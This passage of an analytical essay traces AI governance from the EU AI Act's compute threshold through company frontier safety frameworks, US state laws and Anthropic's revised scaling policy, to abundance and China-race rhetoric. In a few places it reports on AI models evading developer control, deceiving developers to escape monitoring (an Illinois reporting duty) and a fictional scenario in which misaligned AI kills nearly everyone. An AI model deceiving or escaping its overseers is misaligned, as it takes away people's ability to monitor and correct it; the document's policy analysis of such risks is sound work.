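According to Kutterer, negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before they chose 10^25 in the agreement of 8 December. The Spanish text had required developers to evaluate every general-purpose model, but the final agreement required this only for models in the upper tier. This looks like a trade in which Parliament got a larger upper tier and the governments got lighter rules for the lower tier, although the documents do not show who offered what. All developers still had to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that used their models, respect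 copyright law and summarise their training data. The governments' codes remained as codes of practice, which developers could use to show that they complied with the law.

The member states approved the text on 2 February 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*), and the Act entered into force that August. The community that worried about extreme risks was one of several groups that helped get general-purpose models into the Act. It had much more influence on how the Act selects the riskiest models, because its researchers came up with the measure and no other group had a number ready. The community's fears also appear in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which mentions weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves. But legislators applied the measure to a wider set of risks, since "systemic risk" in the final law also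 covers harm to public health and fundamental rights, and illegal or discriminatory content.

### The EU's own vision of AI

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the futures described in the 2019 ethics guidelines by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, the AI Act of 2024 and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. They read each text closely and coded passages under eight headings: the desired future, geopolitics, the values used to justify action, the actors held responsible, whether AI was a problem or a solution, the policy areas involved, the risks, and the job AI was supposed to do. They took the headings from theories of sociotechnical imaginaries and added codes for patterns they had not expected. They define an imaginary broadly enough to include risks to be avoided as well as desirable futures,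 so the concept can also apply to a feared future.

Oleart and Flores Moleón found that the EU's approach changed gradually from its ethics guidelines to the AI Act and the code of practice. The guidelines promised that Europe would become the "home and leader of cutting-edge and ethical technology", but they also dealt with the environment and inequality and warned that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning. The Act presents AI as beneficial in almost every part of society, and its risks as manageable. The code bases trust on documentation, treating a model as trustworthy if its developer can describe, measure and audit it. Oleart and Flores Moleón call this approach technosolutionism, the habit of treating social conflicts as technical problems. They describe the Act's talk of "human-centric" AI as "political bullshit" because it never says which humans are at the centre. They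 also point to the Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan, which expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

The comparison is convincing about what the three texts leave out, such as the energy that AI uses and the people who label its data. It is less convincing about the title's claim that Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley's thinking. The similarities could come from lobbying, which Oleart and Flores Moleón document using other studies, but Bareis and Katzenbach showed that European governments were already describing AI as an inevitable revolution and a race in 2018. The 2019 guidelines also presented ethics as a competitive advantage. The study goes straight from 2019 to the finished Act, so it misses the drafts of 2021 to 2023, in which the compute threshold and the definition of high-impact capabilities appeared.

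The sentence about AGI in the Action Plan is better evidence that ideas passed from AI developers into policy, since the term can be traced to them. By 2025 the EU had taken from their community both the training-compute threshold, which is meant to detect danger, and the term AGI, which names a goal. It uses the threshold to impose legal duties and has so far used the term in a plan for building more AI.

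### A crude measure and its defence

Many researchers consider training compute a bad guide to danger. Heim and Koessler, who defend the threshold, call it "a very crude proxy for risk" because it depends on three links, none of them firm: compute predicts loss, loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete, and several developments support her.

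As algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute each year. OpenAI found that the Transformer could beat a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero matched a Go program from one year earlier with an estimated eight times less. Training a model of any given ability will therefore eventually take less compute than a fixed threshold.

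Developers have also shifted some computation from training to answering. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use more compute for each answer, which improves the result without adding to the training total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, is even harder to deal with. The small model acquires some of the large one's abilities for a fraction of the compute. One of the Act's recitals partly addresses this by counting the compute spent on fine-tuning and generating synthetic data toward the total, but someone must still decide how much of the large model's compute to count toward the small model's total.

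Defenders reply that regulators use compute only to decide which models to examine, and that tests of those models then determine what the developer has to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as a trigger for scrutiny and assigns other purposes to thresholds of capability and risk. Other laws also use a first filter. For example, American environmental officials begin a full study of ecological risk only when a contaminant's concentration passes a set level. No rival measure is available early enough, since nobody can test a model or count its users before it exists.

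This is a good answer to the complaint that the line catches harmless models, because examining them does little harm. It is a weaker answer to the opposite error, because a dangerous model below the line gets no automatic scrutiny. The Commission can designate such a model, but it must first learn that the model is dangerous. The answer also holds only while the duties stay light. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a regime in which only developers who accept oversight could carry out potentially risky frontier training, and access to the latest chips might also depend on accepting it. An error in the line would matter far more under such a regime.

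Heim's own advice has changed with the technology. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because the later stages usually added about 1 per cent. A year later *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the Commission's research service, found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. It recommended counting all computing that directly shapes the finished model unless there was a clear reason to leave it out. Erben and his co-authors admitted that a year earlier "our recommendations would likely have been different". The Commission was still relying for advice on how to count compute on some of the same GovAI researchers who had helped to put it on the agenda three years before.

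### The lines in 2026

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. His position gave him an interest in the matter, but he seems to have been right. By May 2026 more than 30 models had passed the EU's 10^25 threshold, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand report of a count by the research group Epoch AI. Erben and his co-authors had recommended using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the count is right, the threshold now covers more models than that, which gives the Commission a reason to raise it.

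The number of models above 10^26 is more uncertain. Outsiders can apply the formula only if they know a model's size and training data. Erben and his co-authors found that, of the companies building reasoning models in 2025, only China's DeepSeek had published detailed information. The American order would have required developers to tell the government which models crossed the 10^26 threshold.

In the week of Epoch's count, the EU also gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses. Those rules were the core of the 2021 draft, but the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added late and under protest, took effect first. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer and, if necessary, order it to withdraw the model from the European market. Britain's institute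 can do none of this without a company's cooperation. The Commission has not had these powers long enough to show how readily it would use them against a large American company, or against Mistral.

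## Company safety policies that became legal duties

A compute threshold does not specify what a developer should look for in its largest models or what it should do if it finds something. AI companies answered those questions before legislators did, in policies they began publishing in 2023 that are now usually called frontier safety frameworks. These policies name a dangerous capability, describe how the company will test for it and list the safeguards required if a model has that capability. By July 2026, the European Union and three American states had made such policies a legal duty.

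### How a framework works

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The threshold depends on what people could do with the model, so two models of the same size may fall on different sides of it.

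Testing starts with biology questions that researchers can quickly put to a model. If the model does badly, the company can argue that the risk is low. Anthropic's recent models pass most of these tests, but that does not show that the risk is high, because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. A trial with people tests the risk more directly. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had the model with its safeguards off. The plans from the group with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that it had.

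The safeguards deal with misuse and theft. Programs called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company pays outsiders who find ways around them. Other controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

The decision rule connects the test to the safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic's rule was that it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, so it applied the stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. This was an easy case because the safeguards were ready. If they had not been, Anthropic would have had to delay the release.

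### From one company to sixteen

The idea of a "responsible scaling policy" came largely from ARC Evals, a testing group that became METR later in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and helping with tests of whether a model could act autonomously. The policy set graded "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and allowed most of the work to continue, as at Asilomar.

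The conditional form also made the warnings about advanced AI easier to act on. A company could promise to act if a capability appeared, without first settling when or whether it would. The scheme also appealed to evaluators, because test results would now determine whether a company had to act.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk. The company would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" and included tests meant to give early warning that a model was nearing them. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar ones within a few months. That timing is accurate for OpenAI, but DeepMind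 took eight months.

That same month, governments adopted the idea for the first time at the summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

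No government could enforce these commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. At least four of the sixteen companies that originally signed in Seoul therefore still had no framework a year after the deadline.

### From a promise to a duty

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's broad duties into a procedure. A developer that signs the code must give the Commission a framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. It must also define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and go ahead only if the model meets that standard. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. Independent experts led the drafting, with Yoshua Bengio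 as chair of one working group and Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair of another, which gave the research community direct influence over the text.

California followed with SB 53. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency to ensure safety. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

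New York's legislature tried to go further than California in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and no longer contains the ban.

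Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Legislators estimated that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

| Step | Publication | Incident reports | Outside checks | Penalties | Duty to stop |
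|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, before 2026 | The policy itself | No general duty to report to a government | Yearly review of procedure, added in 2024 | None | Yes, with an exception for competition |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A framework | None | Optional | None | Yes, at thresholds the company sets |
| EU code, 2025 | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the Commission | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent testing of models, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the risk exceeds what the company has defined as acceptable |
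| California's SB 53, 2025 | A framework, and a report with each new model | Within 15 days | No audit | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Within 72 hours | No audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None; the amendment removed it |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Much as in California | Within 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

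The state laws apply in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws address "catastrophic risk". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and Illinois define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This could happen through a model helping to make a weapon or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Loss of control, which the 2023 British white paper mentioned in a box about unlikely risks, is now part of a statutory definition.

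The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. An engineer who took the safety community's argument seriously would want to know about this kind of event, but few legislators would have thought of it on their own.

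Illinois's main addition is the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California's nor New York's law requires such an audit, although NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York initially passed a similar requirement.

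The Illinois audit has a precedent in Anthropic's policy, which has an outside party review about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Illinois auditors will face much the same limit. They compare a company's conduct with standards the company wrote, so a company with lax standards can pass the audit without being safe.

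The law does give the standards some force. Attorneys general can sue a company in Illinois for breaking its own framework, whereas nobody could sue over the original policy. However, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which the full law starts to apply. The only outright ban on building or running a model starts in January 2027, when large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before doing either in Illinois. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

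### Anthropic drops its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) still found "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Firm" was too strong a word for Anthropic's commitments. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

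Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that its tests gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to convince others to act, and that the American government had turned towards growth and competition. It also said that no company could reach the highest level of security against theft on its own. The research organisation RAND had judged that level "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies.

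Williams and Freund also fault the old rule for giving Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since an admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They were at first rather negative about the change, but came to accept it because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise nobody would keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their defence of the new policy is reasonable, but it also suggests that the old one had received too much credit.

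Anthropic's founders could have made the argument about competitors in 2023, and the exception they wrote then shows that they had thought about it. By 2026, the state of the race had changed, and so had the consequences of dropping out. A company with more customers and investors also has a stronger commercial reason to avoid a pause, and Anthropic's stated reasons don't rule out that motive.

After the change, Anthropic still promises to keep the safeguards for the weapons threshold described above, whatever its competitors do. For more advanced capabilities, such as the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, the strongest measures are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic will delay a model with such capabilities only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that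 it has yet to match. It will also publish a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

California's law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic made the change, and it did not prevent it. The state laws require a developer to follow its framework but allow the developer to rewrite it. In Illinois, a developer will have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, so a company can revise its standards several times between annual audits.

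Even California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks may not apply to the Anthropic policy that contained the pledge. Anthropic responded to the state's publication requirement with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal obligations. According to a footnote in version 3.0 of the original policy, that policy does not adopt California's definition of catastrophic risk.

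The EU kept more of the pledge. A developer that has signed the code, as Anthropic has, may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and the Commission can order a model off the market under the Act. The company proposes the standard for acceptable risk, which is the weak point. The difficult case would be a developer that considered the danger from frontier models high but argued that its own model added little to what rivals had already released. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows that argument, with extra approval from the company's board and the trust that oversees it. The EU's duty will be much weaker if the Commission accepts the argument too.

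Illinois legislators finished their bill four months after the change, when it was clear how easily a company could withdraw its strongest promise. They responded by having outsiders check whether companies keep their current promises, but still let companies replace those promises with weaker ones.

### Who wrote the rules?

The state laws let companies choose their own thresholds and tests, so the companies still partly regulate themselves. Anthropic counts the laws among the successes of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and says that encouraging transparency frameworks for the industry was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The bill required little new work from Anthropic, which already published most of the information the bill called for, and more from rivals that published less.

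But advocacy groups, not developers, sponsored the bill. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its source. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, so they were unlikely to want the lightest rule available. They and the drafters in Brussels had few models to borrow from besides companies' own policies. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests also suggests that a legislature would have struggled to write precise thresholds into a statute, and that a threshold fixed in 2025 might have been useless by 2027.

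Neither explanation fully accounts for the companies' positions on particular measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the EU code. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. On SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade associations opposed the bill outright.

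In New York, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained in June 2025 that the RAISE Act was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic had not taken an official position. Leading the Future, a political committee that Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch, chose Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, as its first target. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favourably of the law after Governor Hochul secured amendments that removed its ban on dangerous deployments. This is the best evidence of corporate influence, but it does not show that either company asked for the ban to be removed.

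In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for critical harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. These harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). A developer could also have qualified for this protection by accepting the EU's safety requirements or an agreement with a federal agency, the same alternatives OpenAI had proposed to Newsom. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for very little.

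Profit easily explains OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits in return for publishing a document that OpenAI already published. Anthropic's opposition to the bill is harder to explain this way, since it would have received the same immunity. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined a published safety plan and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children.

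OpenAI did not get this in SB 315, which leaves existing legal remedies untouched and requires an audit that was in neither of the other American laws. Borrowing therefore explains the form of these laws better than the idea that legislators simply wrote what the largest developer wanted. Legislators adopted the framework because it already existed, and added their own deadlines, fines and auditors.

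Existing company practice does not explain what the laws left out, because a rule against proceeding without adequate safeguards was the best-known part of that practice. The EU adopted this rule but lets companies define what is adequate. New York's legislature passed a stricter version, which was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Developers had accepted a duty to stop when they alone could decide whether to honour it, and none of the three states has made that duty enforceable.

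## Abundance and the race with China in industrial policy

While legislators in Brussels and the American states were deciding what duties to place on AI developers, those developers were asking governments for land, electricity and customers. They drew on two visions, one of abundance and the other of victory over China in a race that the United States had to win. Both visions had been published before governments announced their largest AI programmes, but so had the governments' own plans for growth and technological leadership.

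### Two essays on abundance

In *The Intelligence Age*, posted on his website on 23 September 2024, Sam Altman promised personal teams of virtual experts, a tutor for every child and eventually "the discovery of all of physics". His claim that superintelligence could be just "a few thousand days" away made headlines (Morris, 2024). Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Altman explained his prediction by saying that "deep learning worked", meaning that models improve predictably with more data and computing power.

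In the English text of his essay, reprinted in Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文*, Altman warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. Abundance therefore had to begin with construction and the capital to fund it. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler asked whether Altman had timed the essay to help OpenAI close a funding round of more than $6 billion.

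Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was about ten times as long and more cautious. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought could arrive as early as 2026. He argued that other things would still limit progress once intelligence was plentiful, since cells take days to grow and drug trials take years. But he estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. He guessed that AI could multiply their rate by at least ten and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

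The essay also proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to the same technology. The coalition would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Amodei called this the "entente strategy", credited it to a forthcoming RAND paper, and compared it to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

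Barkett found four rhetorical operations in both essays. First, each writer exempts himself from the charge that AI executives exaggerate. Amodei criticises leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Second, each presents the technology as the natural course of history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which makes the decisions of a few companies look like a stage of civilisation. Third, both admit risks but subordinate them to the benefits. Altman concedes that the story will not be "entirely positive", then moves straight to the "tremendous" upside. Finally, both make their companies seem indispensable without advertising them, partly through a "we" that shifts between humanity and the company, as in Altman's "we need to drive down the cost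 of compute".

Because rivals have reasons to sound different, Barkett concludes that this pattern comes from the companies' position and not only from their leaders' taste. Two texts offer little support for that conclusion. Barkett compared no essay from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and argues that no other company is in quite the same position, so little could disprove the claim. The study also has no evidence about readers. Barkett is a little hard on Amodei, too. He counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay when there are at least four, and finds that the essay presents AGI as inevitable, although Amodei only assumed for the sake of argument that it would come reasonably soon.

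The language of inevitability can also serve a warning. Amodei uses it more plainly in his January 2026 sequel, which was mainly about danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing a coming "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

### The argument for a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published an essay that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) measured at 50,000 words and 165 pages. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued from trend lines to a state project in five steps:

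1. Training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together that is tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four. In his comparison, four years of such growth, plus the gains from turning models into useful assistants, took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. A second jump of that size makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
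2. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could do AI research. They might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less and so produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and a lead of a few months could be enough.
4. A private company could not protect it from Chinese spies or manage its dangers, and no chief executive should command that much military power.
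5. The American national security agencies would therefore take charge by 2027 or 2028.

In his chapter *IV. The Project*, he imagined AI companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without necessarily being nationalised. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. He presented the project as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but also called it "the only sane one" of the available options. By September 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as he told an audience at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he stood to gain if investors believed the first step of his argument.

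Critics have mostly attacked that step. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* objected that extending the trend would take a "preposterously large number" of chips, enormous amounts of electricity, and more efficient algorithms. Amodei disagreed with the second step. He thought AI would probably help build better AI, but less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would hold progress back. Someone who accepts the first four steps can still reject the fifth, because a government that wants a technology for its army can buy it or regulate it and leave the companies separate.

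Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared these forecasts with events up to May 2026. He found that most of those on technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened export controls instead of tightening them. The audit is one blogger's judgement, and the dates Aschenbrenner gave for the project had not yet passed.

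### A warning that officials also read

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, started from similar premises and was meant as a warning. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he did not trust it to handle AGI responsibly. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China steals one of its models, AI systems take over most of its research, and the company has superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the United States keeps racing and the AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can understand them, but the government still puts the computing power of rival American companies under OpenBrain's control.

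Vice-President JD Vance told the journalist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government might slow AI down if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, and wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not. His answer treated the scenario's Chinese competitor at least as seriously as its misaligned AI. One interview can't show whether the scenario influenced any decision.

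Kokotajlo later stated his recommendation more directly. In a July 2026 report covered by Axios' *First look* (2026), he and his co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would build towards superintelligence slowly and in the open, disclosing everything except the weights of their models.

### Most researchers were not convinced

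When these texts reached Washington, most AI researchers did not share the assumption that AGI was a few years away. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of all respondents, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

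The first survey is a good reason not to treat Aschenbrenner's trend lines as the field's view. It is weaker evidence about dates, because a respondent could reject scaling and still expect a new method to succeed soon. The methods were already changing, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reasoning models such as o1 counted as a current approach. Respondents to the second survey also gave a 10 per cent chance of machines surpassing people at everything within four years, which a cautious government might consider worth preparing for.

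Events since then have supported the forecasters' predictions about the pace of AI progress. The evidence includes the technical predictions that Dubach checked and a January 2026 Axios report that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. That figure covers one company with an interest in the claim, and programming is only one kind of cognitive work. Still, an official who dismissed the trend lines in 2025 because most researchers doubted them would have underestimated the following year's progress.

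### A Manhattan Project on paper

The official proposal closest to Aschenbrenner's project came five months after his essay. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel chartered by Congress (The Washington Times, 2024), advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

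A state-funded race to AGI, carried out by private laboratories under contract, is specific enough to suggest a source, possibly Aschenbrenner's essay, which had been circulating among people close to power. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers that September. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how such a programme would have to be protected from Chinese sabotage, cites her post, the essay and the Commission's report in neighbouring notes, which shows that people interested in the idea saw the three as connected. But the Commission could have reached the idea without the essay, because the Manhattan Project is a familiar comparison in Washington and the Commission's job is to look for threats from China.

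The recommendation was poorly prepared. The Commission's definition of AGI combined two different standards, being "as good as or better than" people in every domain and surpassing the sharpest minds at every task. Its report of nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only in connection with this proposal and offered no evidence that China was racing to build it. American politicians made a comparable mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

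Competition with China was already American policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a large increase in federal AI research to stay ahead. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, two years before Amodei proposed blocking adversaries' access to them. The essays added AGI to what the two countries were competing over. Congress did not fund the programme, so the idea was adopted only in the wording of an advisory report.

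### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump presented Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI, at the White House. NBC Chicago shows Altman speaking beside him in the Roosevelt Room. Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle promised to spend $500 billion on the data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. OpenAI's announcement linked the venture to AGI "for the benefit of all of humanity".

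The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The federal government put in no money, but Trump offered help with permits and electricity. Joe Biden had taken a similar approach a week earlier, when he ordered the Defense and Energy departments to make federal land available for AI data centres.

Altman's essay and Stargate both follow from OpenAI's need for computing power, and the project is older than the essay. Journalists reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, and builders broke ground at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, that June. Oracle delivered the first racks of chips there a year later. By September 2025 part of the campus was running, and the partners had announced five more American sites. The vision of abundance helped present a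 commercial investment as a national achievement. In Aschenbrenner's account the state had to mobilise the money, but private investors were willing to supply it.

### The American AI Action Plan

Two days after the Stargate event, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance" American dominance. The White House science office then asked for comments, and OpenAI sent its proposals on 13 March (The Washington Times, 2025). The government had therefore framed AI policy as a race for dominance before the companies responded. The White House (2025) reported receiving more than 10,000 comments, including submissions from Anthropic, Google and several think tanks that Just Security compared.

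OpenAI (2025) combined both visions in its comment. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, cited Altman's essay for the claim that people stood "at the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity", and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date comes from China's 2017 plan for its AI industry, in which the government aimed to lead the world in AI but did not mention a race to AGI. Lehane mentioned the date in the same sentence as the approach of AGI, which made a commercial target look like a deadline for superintelligence.

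The administration published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", but set no goal of building AGI. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with what the government had done by that date.

| Subject | OpenAI's request in March 2025 | Government action by 23 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Exemption for companies that cooperate with a voluntary federal scheme | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds; only Congress could grant the exemption |
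| Exports | Keep Biden's three tiers of countries, but put more countries in the top tier | Withdrew the three-tier rule; promoted sales of complete American AI systems to allies |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted material | Nothing in the plan |
| Construction | Faster permits, exemptions from environmental review, loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees | Faster permits and new exemptions; a separate order told the Commerce Department to offer financial support |
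| Testing | A single federal contact for companies, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute, that would also test foreign models | Renamed the institute and gave it both tasks |
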